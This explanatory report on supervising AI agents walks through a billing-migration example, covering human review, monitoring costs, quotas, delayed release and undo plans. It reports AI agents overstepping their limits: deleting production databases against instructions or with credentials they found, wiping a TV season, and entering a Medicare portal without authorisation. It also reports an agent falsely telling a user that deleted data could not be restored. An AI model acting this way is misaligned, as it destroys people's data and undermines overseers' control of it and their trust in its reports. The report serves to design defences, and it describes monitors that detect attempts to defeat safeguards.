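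The reviewing model also refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or transferring data without authorisation. But it judges only whether an action should go ahead, and it has no access to what happens inside the sandbox. If the billing agent mistakes cents for dollars in a conversion script, every invoice may be wrong even though every action was authorised. Automated approval therefore limits dangerous actions, but the company still needs other checks to find incorrect work.

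### How much people can review

Reviewers may pay more attention when they are asked to approve fewer, larger decisions. In Anthropic's approval data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of single actions. Some rejections will have reflected a preference for another approach rather than an error. Still, a reviewer reading a plan can notice, for example, that it leaves out customers with annual contracts, which a request to run one database command wouldn't reveal.

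Skilled reviewers soon become scarce once agents produce more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. By April 2026 the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

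| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These figures suggest that each reviewer can do only a limited amount of careful work. If the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and 21% of them received a written comment, the number of commented changes rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment.

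The company did not see an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company also chose which changes to label as AI-written. The study therefore does not show that the lost human review was unnecessary.

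Public code repositories show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, though this gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were common, so agents explain at most part of the difference.

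OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, the company's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. The figure comes from an automated classifier and covers only tasks with a clear outcome. Some interventions may have been changes of mind, so it is not an error rate. Still, success rates from everyday use can include a lot of human help. A company that measures its billing agent's success while engineers are stepping in should not expect the same rate when the agent works alone.

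By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. With that much agent work per person, reviewers have to choose what to look at. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of surveyed developers used AI to decide which changes within a pull request needed their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

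Random sampling is another way to limit how much work is checked, and it works well for common errors. If the billing agent has converted 5% of customer records wrongly, an engineer who compares 60 random customers with their contracts has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 6%, so the engineer should draw extra samples from unusual groups, such as customers with annual contracts or those who changed plans during the month. The random sample is still necessary because the engineer can use it to estimate how common errors are among records that nobody suspected.

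The cost *v* should also reflect how scarce reviewers are. Twelve minutes of an engineer's time may cost $30 in wages, but the cost is higher if another agent has to wait or another change goes through unread. If *v* doubles to $60, the best interval between checks grows from 1.3 to 1.8 human-hours.

### Combining automated tests with human checks

Automated tests cost little to run, so the company can run them often and leave fewer errors for people to find. Suppose a set of tests costs $0.30 per run in computing and catches 60% of the billing agent's errors. The company should run it about every 10 minutes of human work. An engineer then has only the remaining 40% to find, so the best interval between human checks grows from 1.3 to 2 human-hours. The combined cost of checks and errors falls from $47 to about $33 per human-hour.

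This saves roughly $110 on each 8-hour migration. If the tests took an engineer a day to write, at $1,200, they would pay for themselves after eleven migrations, or sooner if they also shortened the final review. For a single migration, a few simple tests may be enough, such as comparing the number of customers and the total amount billed in the old and new systems.

The agent should not be able to change these tests or write all of them, since its tests would repeat its own errors. If it wrongly treats amounts as dollars, it will write a test that expects dollars. A separate model can also review the finished code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe automated code review as a complement to monitoring an agent's actions and reasoning, because it examines the output itself.

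### What automated monitoring costs

A monitor that covers the whole run can find patterns that no single action reveals, such as an agent searching for passwords after the system has refused it access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a monitor. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

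OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the workloads it monitors, though the figure varies widely between them. The estimate covers model development, mainly training and evaluation, not customers' use. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

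If a company ran its own monitor at the same rate, it would pay $3.52 per human-hour in the billing example, or about $28 per migration. The monitor would be worth this price if it immediately caught about one in seven of the errors that would otherwise last until the next check. A monitor designed to detect security violations might catch far fewer billing errors than that.

Response time matters as much as price. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. In that hour, the billing agent could finish the migration. A company with a fast agent should let the monitor pause the run first and have a person review it afterwards. Each false alarm then delays the run, but a real error does no further damage while the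 agent is paused.

The price customers pay for simpler monitoring depends on the product. Anthropic says its approval classifier uses a few extra tokens per action, and in August 2026 the company stopped charging users on several subscription plans for them. With OpenAI's automated approval, the number of reviews depends on how often the agent asks to leave its sandbox. OpenAI's documentation lists blocked network requests, edits outside permitted folders and visits to new websites among the triggers.

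In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the reviewing model accounted for far more turns than the models the customer had chosen. The post doesn't give costs, and a review may use much less computing than a turn of the main agent. A company can measure how much monitoring adds to its own costs by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the bills.

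### A schedule for the billing migration

With the assumed costs and the automated tests above, the company could check the migration as follows:

| When | Check |
|---|---|
| Before the agent changes anything | An engineer reviews the plan against the approved requirements |
| About every 10 minutes of human work | A program compares customer counts, totals and known invoices |
| Before the first change to production records | An engineer examines a trial import, including unusual contracts |
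| At most every 2 human-hours after that | The agent stops while an engineer reviews a sample of records and any failed tests |
| Before any email goes out | An engineer approves the text and the full list of recipients together |
| At the end | An engineer carries out the full 1.6-hour review |

Approving the emails as one batch lets the engineer make a single decision with all the evidence at hand, instead of hundreds of quick approvals. It also leaves time to compare the list with the contracts before the company sends emails it cannot take back.

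The company should record how long each check takes, which errors it finds and which errors it misses that come to light later. After several migrations, these records can replace the assumed figures of $30 and 70%. If the engineers find almost nothing, the agent may be reliable, or the engineers may be tired and missing errors. The company should therefore plant a few known errors and see whether the engineers catch them before it lengthens the interval between checks.

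## Limiting the damage an agent can do between checks

In the billing example, an undetected error does $500 of damage per human-hour. The company can lower that figure by restricting what the agent may change and how fast. It can then check less often and will lose less from an error that every check misses.

### How to calculate exposure

Exposure is the damage an agent can do between making an error and somebody finding it. A simple estimate is:

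exposure = damage per action × actions per hour × hours to discovery

If the system enforces a cap, such as a maximum number of changed records, exposure stops growing once the agent reaches it.

Suppose the billing agent changes 50 live records per human-hour and each wrong record costs $10 to correct, which gives the $500 per human-hour. An error at the start of the 8-hour migration could then do $4,000 of damage before the final review.

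The actions per hour and the hours to discovery must be measured on the same clock. The agent does 8 human-hours of work in one real hour, so an engineer who leaves for a one-hour lunch could come back to 400 wrong records.

The average damage per action also hides large differences between actions. Most actions, such as reading a file, do no harm, but a single command could delete the whole database. The company should separately work out the cost of the worst single action the agent's permissions allow. Such an action does all its damage at once, so more frequent checks would not reduce it.

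Damage can also grow after the agent has stopped. A wrong record may cost $10 to correct before the invoice goes out and much more after the customer has paid it.

### Four incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but its permissions still allowed them. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit then announced that it would separate development and production databases automatically.

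In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent was doing a routine task on a test system when it ran into a problem with its credentials and decided on its own to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

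Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the task required. Railway held deletions for 48 hours when a customer made them in its dashboard, but not when a program requested them. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee told that customer in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

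In another case, from October 2026, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of a TV show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reported a postponed premiere and the loss of "hundreds of days" of production work.

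In the remaining case, the agent entered a system that nobody had given it access to. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. While researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, the agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but did not access individual patient records.

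The breach happened on 18 June, or 19 June in Australia. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July. Thirty days after the discovery, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agency's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

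Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Australia's acting prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregate statistics. The government still had to set up a taskforce, and Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* adds that it switched the portal off and began moving the public data to newer systems. In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

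Time to discovery alone is a poor predictor of the size of a loss. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, while the Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days and did limited harm. Checking every 10 minutes would not have saved the PocketOS database, but using a token without permission to delete it would have.

Reports like these can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many similar runs ended without an incident. The same is true of *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, in which the security vendor Cyera counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker.

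### Separate systems, narrow credentials and read-only access

The company should first let the agent work on a test copy of the system, where engineers can delete a bad conversion of the customer records and start again. The company has to build this copy, keep it realistic and protect any customer data in it. It still has to move the finished work into production, where some errors may appear for the first time.

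As the PocketOS case shows, a test system offers little protection if the agent can find credentials for the live one. The company should remove live credentials from the machine the agent works on and give the agent new ones that work only on the test system. It should also restrict the network addresses the agent can reach. The billing agent needs access to the two billing systems and the code repository, but not the open web.

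On Railway, an account token covers everything the customer has, a workspace token covers one team's area, and a project token can cover a single environment, such as the test system. According to Abdelwahab, the broad token in the PocketOS case was the easiest to create, though a narrower one existed. Railway also runs a connection service for AI tools, where tokens expire quickly and the user chooses which projects each tool can reach.

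This service offers only a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or with the wrong values. Abdelwahab's claim that this restriction prevents an agent from going rogue through the service is therefore too strong. Similarly, short-lived tokens prevent an agent from using a forgotten token months later, but it can still do damage within seconds of receiving a new one.

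An expired token can also interrupt a run. The billing migration takes a little over two hours, including pauses for checks, so a token that lasts three hours would be reasonable.

Within each system, the agent should start with read access and get write access only to the tables it needs. If an engineer spends five minutes on each request for more access, every request costs $12.50 and delays the run. The company can avoid most of these requests by listing the tables the agent used in a trial run.

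The database has to enforce the read-only rule, because neither the nature of the task nor an instruction to the agent will enforce it. The Medicare agent was only supposed to research published statistics, yet it wrote files to a government server. Lemkin had told Replit's agent not to change anything, and Crane said that PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules. An agent with read-only access can still do harm by copying passwords or customer data elsewhere, so the company should block the agent from reading them.

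### Quotas on records and spending

Once the agent has to write to live systems, a quota can limit how much it changes. The table shows the effect of two quotas on the billing migration if nobody checks the work before the final review. The illustrative figures are calculated from the example's 10-hour horizon and constant hazard rate, and the averages include attempts without errors. The quota of 100 records runs out after 2 human-hours, so only an error before then can damage live records.

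| Quota on live records | Most damage in one attempt | Average damage per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $930 |
| 100 in total | $1,000 | $70 |
| 10 per human-hour | $800 | $190 |

The quota of 10 records per human-hour cuts the damage rate from $500 to $100. By the interval formula given earlier, the best interval between checks then grows from about 1.3 to 2.5 human-hours. The damage rate falls to a fifth but the interval only doubles, because the formula takes a square root and the agent still has to repeat faulty work at the same computing cost.

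With the quota, checks and errors together would cost $24 per human-hour instead of $47, and the whole migration would cost about $600 instead of $790. The quota would save even more if the company relied on the final review alone, cutting the cost from $2,280 to about $990.

These savings depend on what the agent does when it reaches the quota. If it continues working on the test copy, it does less damage per human-hour of work. If it waits for the quota to refill and then resumes changing live records, it does as much damage per human-hour as before. The delay gives people more clock time to notice the error, but the company shouldn't lengthen the interval between checks, measured in human-hours.

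The quota also leaves work unfinished. At 10 live records per human-hour, the agent changes only 80 records during the migration, compared with 400 without a quota. The company could treat the 80 as a trial and have an engineer release the rest in one batch after reviewing them. Preparing and releasing that batch would reduce the savings.

A quota should limit the number of records an agent changes rather than the number of commands it runs, because one command can change every record in a table. It should also reflect that some errors do more harm than others. Ten wrong invoices for large customers may cost more than a hundred wrong postal addresses, so the company could limit the total value of the affected invoices as well as their number.

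Spending needs its own limits. The computing for one migration should cost about $141, so a limit of $280 would stop a stuck agent and leave most normal runs unaffected. But it wouldn't cover refunds or credits the agent issued to customers. Those need a separate limit in the payment system, where the agent can't change it.

### Holding changes before they take effect

Delayed release gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those of backups, so even a deletion that takes nine seconds to request can be cancelled during that time.

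The delay can confuse users who expect an immediate result. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw a deleted volume still on the list, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake, so the system should state plainly that the deletion is pending. Delays also add storage costs, and they work only if somebody sees the notice before the delay ends.

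Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply the idea of delayed release to a whole task. Cordon is a research prototype that sits between an agent and its tools. It treats the task as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A task goes through three phases:

1. Prepare: When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a separate copy, which the agent sees in later steps. When the agent tries to send a message or change an outside service, Cordon puts the action in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the action used.
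2. Validate: Cordon checks the file changes and the outbox together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's rules.
3. Commit or abort: If everything passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the approved messages. If not, it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

Checking the whole task can expose problems that no single action reveals. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, and a filter that searches the message for the exact key may miss a reworded version. Cordon records that the summary came from a log containing a secret, so it can hold the message.

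Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks from areas such as coding, customer support and data analysis. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45 tasks, and Cordon stopped the action beforehand each time. In one case, the agent ran a cleanup command in a folder it had permission to use. Cordon blocked the command because it would have deleted more files than the rules allowed.

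Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, prevented the damage in only 14 of the 45 tasks, detected it afterwards in 5 and missed it in 26. But the researchers tested each of the nine kinds of defence on a different set of only five tasks, so a company that combined several defences might prevent damage in more than 14.

The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. Even if the tasks were a random sample of risky work, 45 successes would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 8%.

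All 45 tasks were risky, so they provide little evidence of how often Cordon would block good work. The researchers also ran parts of two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks. Success stayed at 100% on one and rose from 87.5% to 90% on the other, a difference they attribute to chance.

When a person approved every flagged action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Judging by the times with and without the wait, each approval appears to have taken only 12 or 13 seconds, and a careful review would take much longer. Excluding the wait, tasks finished sooner with Cordon than without it, mainly because Cordon cut off harmful runs early, which would save no time on harmless tasks. Cordon's processing made up more than a fifth of the running time, and that share is a better guide to how much it would slow ordinary work.

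Cordon controls only the actions that pass through it, so it does not protect against a plugin that changes an outside system without declaring the change. Like automated approval, it can also let through authorised work that is wrong, such as an import with every amount in cents instead of dollars.

Holding the changes would still help in that case, because an engineer could find the error before it affected any customer. If the billing agent's record changes and emails all stayed in the outbox until the final review, and the review caught every error, failed attempts would cost only computing and review time. The migration would then cost about $660, compared with $790 for live work with six checks.

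This approach does not suit an action if the agent needs a reply to it before continuing, such as an account number from a payment provider. Customers also keep changing their plans while the new records are held, so the company has to compare each one with the current record before releasing it.

### Approving actions by reach and reversibility

For actions that can't wait until the end of a run, the company can require a person's approval only where the possible harm is large.

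In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to select these actions automatically. Their system, GuardedAct, repairs faults in online services made of many connected programs. An AI model proposes repairs from a list of five: restarting a service, draining its traffic, shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, or restoring an earlier configuration.

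GuardedAct tries each proposed repair in a simulation that replays the last five minutes of activity. It then estimates the repair's reach, or blast radius (*B*), across all services within three connections of the target. For each service, it multiplies the service's share of traffic by the fraction of simulated time in which the service was noticeably slower or produced more errors. *B* is the sum of these products.

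The system combines *B* with a reversibility score *r*, from 0 for an action that is hard to undo to 1 for one that is easy to undo:

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max)(1 − r)

*B_max* is the largest reach among the repairs proposed for the same fault. GuardedAct carries out the repair if the confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise refers the decision to a person.

Cai and colleagues set the reversibility scores from 30 past recoveries that people had labelled. From these scores, it is possible to work out how far a repair can reach before it needs approval:

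| Repair | Reversibility score | Runs without approval if its reach is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any reach |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of the largest |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% of the largest |
| Drain traffic | 0.20 | 50% of the largest |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of the largest |

The table shows two weaknesses in the formula. A configuration change never needs a person's approval, even if the simulation predicts that it will disrupt every service. And because the formula compares each repair only with the alternatives, a restart that would do serious damage can go ahead without approval if another proposal is more than twice as bad. For the same reason, the proposal with the largest reach needs approval even if all the proposals are nearly harmless, unless it is a configuration change.

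The researchers tested GuardedAct on a sample social network, running 100 trials for each of five kinds of fault. Collateral damage here means the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Collateral damage | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts freely | 64% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules for each fault | 66% | 19.8% | 0% |
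| Model limited to the five repairs | 78% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in collateral damage came from limiting the model to five repairs. That limit needs no simulation or human approval, so a company should probably try it first. The billing agent could likewise have a short list of permitted operations, such as importing a record, changing a plan or queuing an email, instead of access to every database command.

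GuardedAct's recovery times probably leave out most of the human review. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer to recover on average than the model with five repairs and no simulation, and the simulation accounts for 8.2 of those seconds. That leaves an average of 0.6 seconds for human review, even though people had to approve 35% of the actions.

When the researchers lowered the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.3, recovery rose from 65% to 94% because the system sent fewer repairs to people. But when they removed the threshold, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points. They attribute the fall to secondary failures from risky repairs, but such failures should also have lowered recovery somewhat at a threshold of 0.3.

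The test covered one application, and the simulation assumes a complete map of how the services depend on each other. If the model misdiagnoses the fault and picks the wrong service to repair, GuardedAct will still carry out the repair as long as it looks harmless in the simulation.

A company could fix the formula's main weakness by comparing each action's potential cost with a fixed dollar limit. The billing company might require approval whenever the number of affected customers × the cost per error × (1 − *r*) exceeds $100. If each error costs $10, changing 40 records with a reversibility score of 0.9 gives $40, so the agent could go ahead. Emailing 20 customers, with a score of 0, gives $200, so a person would have to approve it.

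If 35% of the billing agent's 640 actions needed approval, as in the GuardedAct test, an engineer would have to make 224 decisions. At 15 seconds each, these would take 56 minutes and cost $140. The billing agent's actual share should be much lower, because many of its actions only read files, while every action in that test was a repair to a running service.

Approval also has to take long enough to be useful. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that investigates possible intrusions into a computer network. It can choose only from a fixed list of actions, has to find evidence in at least two sources before it reaches a verdict, and needs a person's approval before any change to the network. But the median time from detection to human approval was only 6.3 seconds, too short for anyone to examine much evidence. A company should record how long its own approvals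 take and treat very short ones as a sign that people aren't reading the requests.

### Stopping the agent from outside

A stop switch limits the damage once somebody notices a problem. It should revoke the agent's credentials and cut its network connection, so it works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse while trying to fix it.

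The agent must not have permission to change the switch or to issue itself new credentials. The switch also has to stop any other agents and scheduled jobs that the agent started, and cancel messages waiting in the outbox.

At $500 of damage per human-hour of work, each minute before the agent stops costs about $67. If an engineer takes 30 minutes to answer an alert, the agent can do 4 more human-hours of work and cause $2,000 more damage. The quota of 10 records per human-hour would reduce that damage to $400 if the agent spread its live changes evenly over its work.

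Stopping the agent halfway through a change can also cause damage. If it has created a customer's account in the new billing system but not yet closed the old one, the customer may receive two invoices. The company can reduce this risk by moving each customer in a single database transaction, or by recording which customers are only partly moved.

The company should rehearse a stop on the test system before the migration and measure the time from the alert to the agent's last change. If the stop takes 10 minutes, the agent could change 67 records in that time at its normal rate. The company would then need to lower the quota, let a monitoring program trigger the switch, or accept that exposure.

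## Planning how to undo the agent's actions

Once the agent has stopped, somebody has to repair what it changed. The company should plan these repairs before the run, because some depend on information it must save first, such as the old value of a customer record. The plan will also show which actions nobody can undo, and the company can hold those for approval.

### The agent's state and the world's state

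*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's own state is its context and the beliefs it has built up there. Software can always return it to an earlier point by deleting the later text. Deleting that text doesn't change the state of the world, which includes customer records, payments and emails.

Many agent frameworks let an operator rewind an agent to an earlier checkpoint, but this doesn't reverse the agent's changes to outside services. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, and almost none of those runs had touched a shared system. In a billing migration, a restore would probably be enough even less often.

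### Four classes of action

The plan sorts actions by what the company can do about them afterwards:

- Harmless: the action changes nothing outside the agent. Reading a contract is harmless.
- Restorable: the company can put back exactly what was there before, such as the old version of a file.
- Compensable: the company can't erase the effect but can offset it with a new action, such as a refund for a wrong charge.
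- Irreversible: the company can neither restore the earlier state nor adequately make up for the effect. Deleting the only copy of a record is irreversible.

Zhai and colleagues use nearly the same classes. They prove that once an agent has wrongly taken a compensable action, no planning method can avoid the cost of compensating for it. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it isn't evidence about real agents. But it implies that the company should change the agent's tools, for instance by adding a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end of the job.

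*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the person or program undoing the action must already have permission to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The class of an action can therefore change over time. If the billing agent enters a wrong price, an engineer can restore the old one until the customer receives an invoice with the wrong price. After that, the company also owes the customer a correction and perhaps a refund. By checking the records before the next billing date, the company can catch more errors while they are still restorable.

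Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call. About 62% only read information, while 21.5% fell into the most severe class, which includes anything that sends content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, only 31 (15%) allowed the previous state to be restored exactly. The labels are drafts, and the figures reflect which tools are available, not how often agents use them.

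People also disagree about the classes. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Many tools come with their own safety hints, such as a "read-only" flag, but the hints implied a different class from the draft for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. The company should therefore classify the tools for its own systems. If two people disagree about a tool, they should use the more severe class until a rehearsal shows which class is right.

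The class can also depend on how the agent uses a tool. A database query that begins with "SELECT" usually only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. Read-only credentials are a better safeguard than checking each query's wording.

Classifying actions helps the billing company mainly by letting it prepare the right repair for each one. It does not necessarily reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and found that their guard would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

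### Writing and rehearsing the plan

The company can write the plan in five steps:

1. List every action the agent can take. The list should come from the agent's permissions, because an agent with full database access can delete a table even if the migration never requires it.
2. Classify each action, separately for each stage of the job if the class changes.
3. Record what the repair will need before the agent acts.
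4. Name an owner who has the access and authority to make the repair. An engineer may be able to correct a record but not to issue a refund.
5. Rehearse the repairs on a test copy and measure how long they take.

For the billing migration, part of the plan might look like this:

| Action | Class | Record beforehand | Repair | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a contract | Harmless | Nothing | None | None |
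| Edit code in a private copy | Restorable | Version history | Return to the earlier version | Engineer |
| Change a live record before invoicing | Restorable | Old value | Write the old value back | Billing engineer |
| Charge a customer | Compensable | Contract amount and payment reference | Refund the difference | Finance manager |
| Email customers their new prices | Compensable | Recipients and text | Send a correction | Support manager |
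| Delete the old system's only copy of a record | Irreversible | A full backup, which makes it restorable | None without the backup | Head of billing approves it first |

*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) proposes a similar document for network services run by agents. For each service, the document lists what the system must check, record, recover and audit. Its format is a useful model, but the proposal is not evidence that such plans reduce losses.

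The rehearsal has to include changes that other people make after the agent's error. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a small text file. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased anything a colleague had added since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

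In a similar database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row somebody else had added to it. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a rehearsal that compared only those two states would have counted the undo as a success.

The billing company's test should therefore include simulated customers who change their plans between the agent's error and the repair. A safe procedure restores an old value only if nobody has changed the record since the agent did, and sends the other records to an engineer.

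### Undoing steps in reverse order

When a job's steps depend on one another, the order in which they are undone matters. Database engineers handle this with sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) explains the method and adapts it to AI agents. A saga divides a long job into small transactions that take effect one at a time, each paired with a compensating action that undoes it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

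Moving one customer to the new billing system could be a saga of four steps:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Create an account in the new system | Delete the new account |
| 2. Close the account in the old system | Reopen the old account |
| 3. Issue an invoice from the new system | Issue a credit note |
| 4. Email the invoice to the customer | Email a correction |

If a check after step 3 finds that the invoice is wrong, the software issues a credit note, reopens the old account and then deletes the new one. If it deleted the new account first, the customer would briefly have no account, so there would be nowhere to post the credit note. The email comes last because it is the hardest step to undo.

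Other people can see a saga's work before it is finished. If the new system collects payment automatically, the customer may have paid the wrong invoice before the credit note arrives, and the company then owes a refund too. Each compensating action therefore has to check the account's current state. The action can also fail, for instance because the payment provider is offline, so the software has to alert the owner if a repair remains unfinished.

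Conventional sagas start undoing steps when one reports a failure. But an agent's wrong step often reports success. For example, a billing system will accept an invoice for the wrong amount. The saga therefore needs its own checks to catch such errors before the email goes out.

The company must also decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues studied users who changed their request while an agent was working. Their method goes back to just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting over and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

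That rule is risky when the problem is an error rather than a changed request, because it ignores restorable actions. Suppose the billing agent writes a faulty conversion script early on and sends the first wrong email hours later. A company following the rule would go back only to just before the email and keep the faulty script. It should use the logs to go back to where the error began.

### What tests of undo systems show

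Undo functions are rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that researchers focus more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to govern or recover it. The survey does not show how many agents in use lack an undo function, because it mainly covers agents with lasting memory and includes benchmarks and other work with little to undo. It also describes its selection as a map of the field rather than a full census.

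SagaLLM records each operation's inputs, outputs, reasoning and compensating action, as well as the operations that depend on it. When something fails, the system uses these dependencies to work out what to undo. If a flight booking fails, for example, the system would cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on it.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, such as getting relatives to a Thanksgiving dinner despite a late flight. Without SagaLLM, some models lost track of what had already happened. After a traffic alert at 1:00 pm, DeepSeek R1 made a plan in which a driver set off for an airport he had already reached at 12:40. This is a good reason to keep the record of completed actions outside the agent's context. But the tests involved no real bookings or payments, so they provide little evidence that the compensating actions would work.

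*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services. The system allows only actions that have a matching undo operation. Where possible, it replaces a destructive action with a reversible one, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

STRATUS groups up to 20 commands into one repair attempt. It scores the service's condition before and after, based on alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the attempt makes the score worse or crashes the service, a separate undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. STRATUS can then try another repair from the original state.

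Chen and colleagues compared this design with two simpler versions on 13 simulated faults, using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average cost per fault | Cost per repaired fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 | $0.88 | $1.27 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 | $0.93 | $4.03 |
| No retry | 2 | $0.16 | $1.06 |

Retrying helped much more when the system first undid the failed attempt. With only 13 faults, however, the 95% intervals are wide, at 39% to 91% for the full system and 5% to 54% for retries without undo. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS exploited a flaw in eight, where restarting the affected software made the simulated fault disappear. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

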